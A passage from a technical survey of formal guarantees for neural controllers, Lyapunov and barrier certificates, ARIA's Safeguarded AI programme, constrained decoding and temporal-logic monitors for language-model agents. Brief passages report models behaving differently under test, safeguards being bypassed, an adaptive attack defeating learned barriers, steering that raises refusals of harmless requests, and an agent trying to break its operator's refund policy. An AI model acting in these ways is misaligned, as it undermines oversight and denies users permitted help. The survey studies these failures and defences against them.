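| Cruise control | 6 | keep a safe distance for 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | the same | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
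| Quadrotor | 12 | settle at the right height within 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | not proved |
| Aeroplane | 12 | stay within limits on angle and sideways position for 2 s | violation found | violation found | violation found |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | obey a speed limit that depends on distance for 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

The quadrotor has far too many variables for a grid calculation that finds the best control from every state. CORA's task is easier because it only follows one given controller from a small set of starting states, in this case positions and speeds within 0.4 of zero with the quadrotor level and not rotating. CROWN-Reach had to divide this set into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a set a hundred times narrower in each direction.

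The number of variables is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is to verify. The docking problem has only four variables, and simulations suggest that its controller works, but nobody has yet proved that it meets the full requirement. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. Frequent control steps also make verification harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds, and CORA could verify it only after each range of starting values had been cut to 40% of its original width.

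Training can make a network easier to verify. CORA verified a navigation controller trained on sets of nearby states about 180 times faster than one trained on single points, though both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

All the controllers in the competition are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the set of solved problems hardly changed from 2025. Tools can analyse larger networks on their own, without a machine to control. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in a separate competition for this task, with 25 sets of benchmarks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scale and the narrow range of properties that tools can express as open challenges.

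### Training a certificate with the policy

A certificate can prove how a system behaves over time without following its trajectories step by step. In the two-neuron example, define V(x) = |x|. The controller halves V at every step, whatever the state. Checking this for a single step proves that the state approaches zero and never moves further away. A function like V, which is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere and falls along every trajectory, is called a *Lyapunov function*. Barrier functions are certificates for "always" requirements.

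For a complicated machine, engineers can make V a neural network, train it together with the policy, and then use a tool such as α,β-CROWN to check the condition on every state in a region. The tool accepts only box-shaped regions, but a certificate usually covers a curved region, such as the states where V is below some level ρ. Li and colleagues therefore use the tool to prove that, for every state in a surrounding box, either V is at least ρ, or V falls by the required amount and the next state is still in the box. Checking that V falls throughout the box would often fail even for a valid certificate.

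Certificates for several requirements can be combined if they all concern the same policy. For a barrier function h, an engineer can check either that *some* available input satisfies its inequality in each state, or that the input chosen by a particular policy π does. The first check is useful for designing a filter, but h_A and h_B for the two walls both pass it. Checking both inequalities for one policy,

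ḣ_A(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh_A(x) and ḣ_B(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh_B(x),

would reveal the conflict, because no policy satisfies both everywhere in the region where both functions are non-negative.

A certificate is invalid if even one state violates its condition, but ordinary training tolerates a few errors. One remedy is to search for violating states, called counterexamples, add them to the training data and train again. Another is to train directly on the verifier's bounds. The program divides the region into boxes, calculates the worst case the bounds allow in each, and adjusts the networks to improve it. It splits any box where this fails. Li and colleagues report that for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, a model trained on bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

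Wang and colleagues warn that a certificate in this sense is not necessarily quick to check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) handles disturbances on six simulated systems and speeds up verification considerably, but the computation it needs still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. The method still cannot handle very large systems, such as networks of many machines.

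### Random disturbances and chains of tasks

If the disturbances are random, there may be no controller that can guarantee success, but a certificate can still bound the probability of failure. The idea comes from gambling, where someone who starts with £1, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching £100. The gambler's money is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected value never rises.

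Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use a supermartingale V for reach-avoid tasks. It is never negative, and it satisfies four conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- Outside the target, V is at least some positive number δ.
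- Outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, its expected value after one step is at most γV, for some γ below 1.

V cannot keep shrinking while it stays above δ, so the system eventually reaches either the target or the level λ. By the gambling argument, the probability of reaching λ is at most 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues improve this bound by using the fact that V is expected to shrink. If the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, the probability of success is at least

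1 − γᴺ/λ.

In one of their examples, with λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, the improvement raises the guarantee from 99% to almost 99.9%.

They then combine policies along a graph of tasks. In their test, an agent had to cross a three-by-three grid of rooms without hitting a wall, while random noise disturbed its movements. A single policy trained for the whole trip occasionally hit a wall, and the method could not certify it. So they trained a policy and a certificate for each shorter trip between rooms, spending at most four hours on each trip.

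A route's guarantee is the product of the guarantees for its parts. For example, the agent can go from the first room to the next with probability at least 75.1%, and from there to the room beyond with probability at least 71.4%, so the guarantee for the whole trip is 53.6%. A single policy for the whole trip has a guarantee of 57.7%, so the program keeps that policy instead. The two trips don't need to be independent for the multiplication to be valid, because the second certificate covers every state in which a successful first trip can end. Splitting a task is useful when it makes certification possible, but each extra part lowers the product.

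The agent reached the far corner by following three certified policies in sequence. The simplest way to divide the task, which went through the bottom right room, could not be certified, and this would have been hard to predict from the floor plan.

The method handles reach-avoid tasks combined in sequence or as alternatives, but not an arbitrary AND of two tasks. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains similar certificates for continuous-time systems. It notes that existing neural policies often fail certification, and that engineers then retrain them repeatedly with little indication of what to improve.

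### Certificates for networks of machines

Dividing the system into parts could make larger proofs possible. A hundred machines with two state variables each have 200 variables in total, far too many for current tools. Checking one machine at a time involves only its two variables and a limit on how its neighbours can affect it.

That limit is essential. Suppose two machines affect each other as follows:

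x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + ax₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + ax₁(t).

Without the connection, each machine is stable because its state halves at every step, and |x₁| and |x₂| are valid Lyapunov functions. With a = 0.3, the larger of the two still falls by at least 20% per step. With a = 0.6, the connected system is unstable, and two machines that start at 1 both move to 1.1, then 1.21, and so on.

An assume-guarantee contract can express the missing condition. Each machine assumes that the other has stayed between −1 and 1 so far, and guarantees that it will stay in that range for one more step. Both machines meet this contract whenever a is between 0 and 0.5, and Abadi and Lamport's induction then proves that they stay in range for ever. In April 2026, Capucci and Myers published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions by assume-guarantee reasoning. For random systems, Lavaei, Perez and colleagues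 (2023) learn the policies themselves compositionally in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems*.

### Adding up probabilities

Suppose one policy meets each of 20 requirements with a probability of at least 0.99. The probability that at least one requirement fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate failure probabilities. This rule, called the *union bound*, gives

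P(all 20 hold) ≥ 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80.

If a policy meets each of 20 requirements with probability 0.99, the union bound guarantees that it meets all of them with probability at least 0.80, however the failures are related. The actual probability is 0.80 if no two failures happen on the same run, about 0.82 if the failures are independent, and 0.99 if the requirements all fail on the same runs. To guarantee 0.99 for all 20, the policy would have to meet each requirement with probability 0.9995. With 100 requirements at 0.99 each, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.

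The rule also needs every probability to refer to the same policy, so it could not combine the separate tests for the two walls.

Independence matters more for backup systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² cases. Two independent obstacle detectors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand would both miss only one in a million. But if fog causes both to fail, they could still both miss one in a thousand. An engineer who multiplies the two rates has to justify assuming independence.

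### From a controller to a whole AI system

Dalrymple and colleagues propose similar guarantees for AI systems much more general than a quadrotor controller. The 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
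- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The main argument for this approach is that testing cannot rule out a failure that no tester has found. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% per decade fail now that engineers understand the theory better.

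A mathematically sound proof may still rest on flawed inputs. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything an AI system might do to people. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is difficult to formalise in general, but they reply that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions, that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting, and that a verifier can use several specifications or a probability distribution over them. The second reply is convincing for a power grid, where operators can list the permitted voltages, but much less so for a general assistant. Several specifications can also conflict with one another.

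The world model is a harder problem because it has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using many models at once and, where feasible, allowing for more outcomes than can really occur. A proof that covers the extra outcomes is still valid for the real ones. But the extra outcomes can make the requirement impossible to prove, as they did for interval arithmetic, or impossible for any controller to meet.

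Another objection is that every guarantee applies only to the model in which it was proved. In the ARCH-COMP report, for example, three tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into the required range when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, and in that model the same network misses the range. Both results are correct for their own models, but at most one of those models matches the machine that someone would build.

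Dalrymple and colleagues answer that testing relies on assumptions too. If an autonomous car drives a million miles safely, its record is evidence about future miles only if conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. The assumptions in a formal model are at least explicit, so others can examine them. That is a good reason to prefer a proof to the same amount of testing, but it does not make the model right. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI experts, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), and a proof addresses only the first.

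### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, tried to put these ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple designed. ARIA published the first plan for the programme in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

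In 2025, ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November. General models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and widened the programme from physical control systems to software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

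In May 2026 Nora Ammann, the new programme director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* and gave a second reason for the change. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to advanced AI. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where there is already evidence that the approach works. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The cost of such proofs has risen steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes that AI can reduce it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

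The plan still includes neural certificates. Ammann describes them as far easier to check than to find, so AI could do the search and a small trusted program could check the result. Many mathematical proofs have this property, but for neural controllers it is still more of a hope, since checking a certificate can itself become intractable as the number of state variables grows.

### What AI-generated proofs change

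AI systems now prove major open conjectures and write the proofs in a form a computer can check line by line. This greatly reduces one obstacle, the skilled labour of finding a proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because the checker accepts only valid steps. ARIA notes that a proof is harder to cheat on than a set of tests because it has to cover all cases. The same ability could help engineers find Lyapunov functions, write contracts for the parts of a large system, or prove that a list of requirements is unrealisable before anyone trains a policy.

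The aeroplane controller in ARCH-COMP violates its specification, so no prover, however good, can verify it until somebody changes the controller or the specification. It is also unclear whether short proofs exist for very large networks. A proof about hand-written software can follow the programmer's reasons for why it should work, but a trained network comes with only its weights, and current tools often have to divide its inputs into thousands of cases.

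AI-generated proofs also don't establish that the world model and the specification are right. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these two inputs as proofs become easier to produce, so part of the programme studies how people can write and audit them. A contradiction among the world model's assumptions is especially easy to miss. Such a model permits no trajectories, so every specification holds, as in the unsound proof rule that Alur and Henzinger described. A checker would accept a proof that the system never causes harm and also a proof that it always does. A more powerful proof search is more likely to find and use such a contradiction, so engineers should first check that the model permits the trajectories they expect to see.

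## Constraining the text a language model generates, 2022 to 2026

A proof about a robot depends on how accurately its dynamics are modelled. Text has much simpler dynamics. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary) at a time, and before each step it gives every token a probability. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) treats this as a dynamical system whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added at the end, so there is no model error.

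Text is easier to constrain than a robot's behaviour for two other reasons. While a model writes a single reply, nothing else acts on the text, so a specification is realisable whenever some continuation satisfies it. A program can also delete tokens before anyone reads them, whereas a robot cannot undo a fall.

A program can check exactly whether a text is valid JSON, a common data format, or has at most 100 words. Requirements on meaning, such as harmlessness, are harder to specify because no program can check them exactly, so they depend on a learned classifier.

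### Masking tokens

Engineers usually enforce requirements on form with a *mask*, which gives forbidden tokens a probability of zero. Suppose a model has to write a three-digit code, one token per digit, whose digits never decrease.

1. An automaton reads the text so far. Its state records the position in the code and the last digit, for example a 7 in first place.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, the program checks whether the text could still become a valid code after that token. Here only 7, 8 and 9 pass.
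3. The program sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It draws the next token from these probabilities and starts again.

*GrammarRL* (2026), as in step 2, defines a token as allowed if the text can still be extended to a valid one after the token is added. The mask therefore keeps the text in the safe set.

A finite automaton cannot match arbitrarily deep nested brackets, so programming languages and JSON need a parser, which can keep track of all the open brackets. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses a parser that takes an unfinished text and a grammar and returns the allowed next tokens. Poesia and colleagues had called such a component a "completion engine" in 2022.

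Tokens rarely line up with the symbols of a grammar. A single token may contain both an opening brace and a quotation mark, which are separate symbols in JSON. If a mask permits only one symbol at a time, the model has to build the text from unusual tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can lower accuracy significantly. Its decoder, DOMINO, avoids the problem with little or no loss of speed, and in many cases is faster than unconstrained generation. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) works out in advance which combinations of grammar symbols the vocabulary can produce, so the decoder can ignore the others.

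A mask enforces only the safety property that the text can still be completed, so it does not guarantee that the model will complete it. In JSON, a model can keep adding characters to a quoted string forever, and the mask allows every token. A length limit in the automaton solves this, because the mask then also blocks tokens that leave too little room to finish.

### Masks for several constraints

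Now suppose the code must also end in 5. A mask for this requirement alone allows any digit in the first two places and only a 5 in the third. If the decoder accepts every token that both masks allow, it may start with a 7, since 789 satisfies the first requirement and 705 the second. But after "77", the first mask allows only 7, 8 and 9 and the second only 5, so the decoder is stuck. If it picks each digit at random from those that both masks allow, 74% of attempts get stuck. The supervisors that let a robot pick up a parcel and then forbade both ways of driving had the same problem.

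A mask computed from the product automaton prevents dead ends. As in synthesis, the program first removes every state from which no valid code can follow, here every state whose last digit is above 5. The mask therefore allows only 0 to 5 as the first digit. Every remaining state leads to another remaining state or to a finished code, and all 21 codes that satisfy both requirements are still possible.

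The construction produces a larger automaton. It also works for one automaton and one grammar with nested brackets, but not in general for two such grammars. Without a length limit, no algorithm can always decide whether two context-free grammars, the usual kind for programming languages, have any text in common.

### How masking changes the probabilities

Even a mask without dead ends can distort what a model writes. Suppose someone asks where a traveller is going, and the answer must be a country. The model starts with "New" 90% of the time, then continues with "York" (99%) or "Zealand" (1%). The other 10% of the time it writes "Sri Lanka".

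"Sri Lanka" thus has a probability of 0.1 and "New Zealand" only 0.009. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the ideal as keeping the relative probabilities of any two valid texts. By this rule, the answer should be "Sri Lanka" 92% of the time. But the mask allows both first tokens, so the model still writes "New" 90% of the time and then has to add "Zealand".

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, in which a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. This leaves 17 valid strings. A model that assigns every string the same probability should write 00000 one time in 17, but with a mask it writes 00000 half the time.

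*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives the size of the distortion. If aₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, masking multiplies the probability of a valid text by

1 / (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

For "New Zealand" this is 1/(1 × 0.01) = 100, which turns 0.009 into 0.9. The distortion is small if the model would nearly always have followed the format anyway.

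To remove the distortion, the decoder has to multiply each token's probability by w, the chance that the model would go on to complete a valid text without a mask. In the example, w is 0.01 after "New" and 1 after "Sri". This is a kind of value function. Computing it exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid completions, which is rarely practical, so researchers approximate it:

- *Grammar-aligned decoding* learns w from its own attempts. Its algorithm, ASAp, first assumes that w is 1 everywhere. Once it has written "New Zealand", it knows that only 1% of what follows "New" is valid, and from then on it starts with "Sri" 92% of the time.
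- *Ctrl-G*, which Honghua Zhang, Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks ahead with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text that learns to imitate the language model. A program can combine this simple model with an automaton and add up all its valid completions efficiently. The constraint holds even if the imitation is poor, but the probabilities are then less accurate.
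- *Sequential Monte Carlo* writes many texts in parallel. Of 100 copies, about 90 start with "New" and 10 with "Sri". After the next token they get weights of 0.01 and 1, and a new draw of 100 copies according to these weights contains about 8 with "New Zealand".

According to *TreeCoder* (2025), ASAp, sequential Monte Carlo and a method that repeatedly revises finished texts all converge to the undistorted distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo runs well on graphics processors but needs more memory. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) accepts some distortion in exchange for much less computation, and its method did about as well as methods without distortion on the tasks tested. *GrammarRL* keeps the mask and trains the model with it, using rewards for the finished text.

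The undistorted distribution isn't always what a designer wants. Suppose a model usually answers "No, because…", but the format requires a bare "Yes." or "No." A plain mask gives "No.", which matches the model's usual answer, while a corrected decoder may give "Yes." because the model writes "Yes" without an explanation more often than it writes "No" without one.

### Effects on accuracy

Masks help most when a model often breaks the format. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses automata to constrain models that fill in tokens in any order, so that every output satisfies its constraints by construction. Without constraints, one such model, Dream-7B, got 63.9% of a set of function calls right when it always chose the most likely tokens, but only 22.3% when it sampled tokens. Much of the loss came from broken formats, and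 with constraints, sampling was almost as accurate as choosing the most likely tokens.

Model size also affects how much constraints help. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), constraints that matched the task helped a small model, Gemma-2-2B, more than they helped the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

### Safety filters for meaning

For requirements on a text's meaning, researchers have adapted safety filters from control theory. Miyaoka and Inoue's CBF-LLM uses a barrier condition. Two other systems learn value functions instead: BRT-Align, presented in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025), and ReGuard, presented in *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025).

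| | CBF-LLM | BRT-Align | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | the text so far | the model's internal activations for the latest token | an encoding of recent observations and actions |
| Failure set | texts that a classifier does not rate as positive | texts that a classifier rates as offensive | events such as a crash or an overspent budget |
| Training signal | none beyond the ready-made classifier | classifier scores along the model's own replies | distance from failure in a simulator |
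| Intervention | block tokens that lower the score too much | shift the activations | replace the action with a learned fallback |

In CBF-LLM, h(x) is the classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". A token t passes if

h(x with t added) ≥ γh(x),

with γ between 0 and 1. This is the discrete-time version of the barrier inequality. With γ = 0.4, a text with a score of 0.5 may drop to 0.2 at the next token but no lower. With γ = 0, the filter is an ordinary blocklist that stops only tokens that make the text non-positive.

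Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested the filter on Llama 3 8B with 50 openings from Reddit that the model would otherwise have continued in a non-positive way. Another language model rated the texts for positiveness. Unfiltered texts scored 0.24, and filtered ones scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for γ up to 0.8. The blocklist scored 0.37, so the barrier condition had no clear advantage over it. With γ = 1, the rating rose to 0.66, but one text ended in a string of cheerful hashtags. Generation also slowed to 0.55 seconds per token, compared with 0.11 without a filter and about 0.14 with a lower γ.

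The filter also blocks sentences that start negatively and end positively, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!". Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried a version that evaluates three tokens at a time. With two candidate continuations per step, none of its texts were non-positive, compared with 30% for a method that only picked the better candidate.

BRT-Align uses a value function to estimate the worst score the classifier will give at any later point if the model continues with the most likely tokens. When this estimate falls below a threshold, the system tries small random changes to the activations and applies the one with the best estimated value.

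Karnik and Bansal tested it on five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and on three collections of prompts. It typically flagged offensive replies 7 to 10 tokens in advance. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 98% of the unsafe replies but also flagged 25% of the safe ones. If one reply in ten is unsafe, about 70% of the flags would be false alarms. Steering made 54% to 85% of the unsafe replies safe, depending on the model, but some steered replies made less sense. For example, one included a request to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm. The same classifier defined the failure set and scored the results, so the test cannot reveal the classifier's mistakes.

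ReGuard defines failure by what happens in the world. In one test, a language model steers a simulated car using a written description of its surroundings. The guardrail, a fine-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters, learns from simulated outcomes how close each action will eventually bring the car to a crash. It also learns a fallback policy that keeps the car as far from failure as possible.

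When ReGuard drove by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version that could read the car's true position and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training. In a shopping test, ReGuard brought 7 of 8 baskets below a $50 budget before checkout. GPT-4o also brought 7 below budget, and the small model without the training brought 5.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a guardrail to recognise only actions that cause a crash at the next step. It barely raised the success rate, even with a good recovery policy attached, because it had learned the permitted set rather than the safe set and so flagged danger only when it was too late to recover.

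### What the guarantees cover

CBF-LLM keeps a guarantee because it computes the classifier's score on the exact next text. If the opening has a non-negative score and an allowed token always exists, every later text also has a non-negative score. Miyaoka and Inoue assume the second condition. The guarantee covers only the score, not the text's meaning, and nobody has shown that the set of texts the classifier permits is also a safe set.

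With a learned value function, even the score is no longer guaranteed. BRT-Align also gives up the exact transition, because it keeps only one token's activations and discards the rest of the model's memory, so two texts with the same activations at that token may continue differently. ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback failed to prevent an accident. It is also trained for one fixed specification, so it must be retrained for each new requirement.

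Stronger theorems exist for simplified models. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* treats a language model as a continuous-time system and proves that controlling only the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild conditions a barrier function. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) explains that for a toxicity classifier this holds for almost every choice of the model's weights. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the result so that the score also stays a set distance from the toxicity threshold.

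This margin can absorb errors in the classifier. If a smooth substitute for the classifier never differs from the original by more than 0.03 and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1, the original classifier still has a margin of 0.07. This requires a known limit on the error, and no such limit exists for the gap between a toxicity score and actual harm. Singh and colleagues also point out that their model leaves out separate layers, rounding and the random choice of tokens, so the theorem does not apply to a language model in use.

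### Several requirements on meaning

Miyaoka and Inoue suggest that a designer could add a second filter, such as one for readability, without changing the first. They did not test this, and the three-digit code shows what can go wrong when each filter checks only its own requirement.

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a separate barrier function on the activations of Qwen2-1.5B for each of 14 categories of harm, such as fraud and violence, and combined them using Molnar and Ames's smooth minimum. On 1,120 new prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 22.8% without steering to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier and 0.86% with all 14 combined.

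This result depends on the smoothing parameter κ, which was only 0.01. For 14 barriers with similar values, this puts the smooth minimum about 264 (ln 14/0.01) below the true minimum, so the merged function is negative everywhere unless the barrier values run into the hundreds. The system then steers at every token, even if the text violates none of the barriers, and pushes up the average of all 14. With κ between 1 and 50, where the merged function is much closer to the true minimum, between 4.3% and 9.0% of replies were harmful, which was mostly worse than with a single barrier. The 0.86% therefore seems to result more from constant, strong steering than from the conjunction.

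A version that solved a quadratic program with all 14 inequalities left 1.8% of replies harmful, which is better evidence for the conjunction. These inequalities are unlikely to conflict if the push can be any size, because 14 directions can hardly cancel in a space of more than a thousand dimensions. However, a push that satisfies every barrier need not lead to a useful reply, since a refusal satisfies every "never" requirement. In a separate test with the same model, stronger steering raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 29% to 77%.

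The learned barriers also do not stop a determined attacker. On Gemma-2-9B, none of nine known types of attack succeeded against the steering, but an attack that adapted to the defence succeeded 53% of the time. The merged version is fast. It added 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrected, and with 60 barriers it needed about 9 milliseconds, compared with 275 for the quadratic program.

Other methods repair the text or balance goals instead of filtering. *RBCBF* (ICML 2026) returns to an earlier point in the text and continues from there under a barrier condition. Multi-objective decoding mixes the predictions of models tuned for different goals. Like a sum of rewards, it can trade one goal against another, so it does not enforce their conjunction.

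The harm rates for the merged barriers do not measure how often replies met all 14 requirements at once, because each reply was judged only as harmful or not. Meeting several requirements at once has been easier to study for instructions in a prompt, which nothing enforces during generation. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that models meeting individual constraints 45% of the time may meet all the constraints in a prompt only 12% of the time.

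A low joint score may only mean that no text could have satisfied every constraint, so the score is fair only if the constraints are compatible. The benchmark *SEQUOR* (2026) kept a group of three constraints only if all its judges agreed that a reply could satisfy them together in at least 70% of the tasks tried. Several models then attempted each remaining combination of constraints and task, to check whether at least one reply met all three constraints.

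## Rules over the tool calls of language model agents, 2023 to 2026

A language model that only writes text can affect the world only through its readers. An *agent* built on a language model can also call tools, which are functions that another program runs for it. To refund a customer, for example, the agent writes the name of a refund tool, an order number and an amount. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes its next step.

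Most rules for language model agents now apply to their tool calls. Each call is a separate event whose name and arguments a program can read exactly, without a classifier to interpret them. The program also logs the calls in order. An agent can move money only by running a tool, regardless of what the model writes in its reasoning.

Some tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the operator's policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the effects in τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. In its airline tasks, the agent can cancel a booking in violation of the policy, and the tool reports success. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures on these tasks, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error.

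### Verdicts on an unfinished session

Agent sessions end, so rules for them use LTL on finite trajectories (LTLf), which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out in 2013. LTLf has the same operators as LTL, but "eventually" means before the session ends.

A monitor has to judge a session while it is still running. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use four verdicts from earlier research on monitoring programs:

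| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | no continuation can break the rule | "check the policy at some point", after the check |
| Currently satisfied | the rule holds if the session stops now | "at most two refunds", after one refund |
| Currently violated | the rule fails if the session stops now, but the agent can still fulfil it | "confirm every refund", after an unconfirmed refund |
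| Permanently violated | no continuation can repair the violation | "at most two refunds", after a third refund |

A monitor can block any call that would make a violation permanent, but, as Schneider's result implies, it cannot enforce "confirm every refund" by blocking calls. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, therefore reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent still does not act.

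### From a sentence to a blocked call

Suppose the policy says "issue a refund only after a policy check". Xiao and colleagues write this rule as

(no refund until check) or (always no refund).

The second half removes the liveness part of "until", so a session without a refund needs no check.

The formula corresponds to an automaton with three states:

- *Unchecked* is the starting state. A policy check leads to "checked", a refund leads to "broken", and any other action changes nothing.
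- *Checked* is permanent, because no later action can break the rule.
- *Broken* is permanent too.

The agent proposes a $50 refund without checking the policy. Before the tool runs, the monitor determines which propositions the call makes true, here "refund" but not "check". The automaton would move to "broken", so the monitor rejects the call and leaves the automaton in "unchecked". The agent receives a message that it must check the policy first. Once it has done so, the monitor allows the same refund.

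The formula is probably looser than the policy's author intended, because it lets the agent refund any order, for any amount, after a single check. A designer can add conditions on a call's arguments or on running totals, such as a maximum refund. ContrAgent keeps these numbers outside the automaton so that the automaton stays finite.

In practice, ContrAgent rewrites the formula after each action to show what remains to be done, as LTL2Action does, instead of building the automaton in advance. It reports a violation when the formula reduces to "false", which can happen after a violation has already become unavoidable.

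### Agent-C: a solver checks every call

Earlier systems had placed formal rules between a language model and its actions. Safety Chip, which Yang, Raman and colleagues first circulated in 2023, used LTL formulas to block unsafe actions by robots that a language model controlled. Wang, Poskitt and Sun followed in 2025 with AgentSpec, in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents.

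*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) presented Agent-C, whose rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the tools' databases. One rule for an online shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card, so the system has to look up how the customer paid. In one test, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the customer on to a human.

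Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record of the session and uses the Z3 solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the whole specification. If none could, Agent-C discards the call. With open-weight models, it combines this check with token masking and can go back to an earlier point in the text. Commercial providers do not expose the necessary token probabilities, so with Claude and GPT-5 Agent-C requests a complete new call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally complies with the specification.

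They tested the system on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something forbidden. Each cell gives the retail result, then the airline result.

| Agent | Kept the rules, ordinary tasks | Kept the rules, adversarial tasks | Completed ordinary tasks within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% / 70% | 24% / 47% | 77% / 42% |
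| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 80% / 44% |
| GPT-5 | 92% / 71% | 71% / 78% | 71% / 38% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 74% / 43% |

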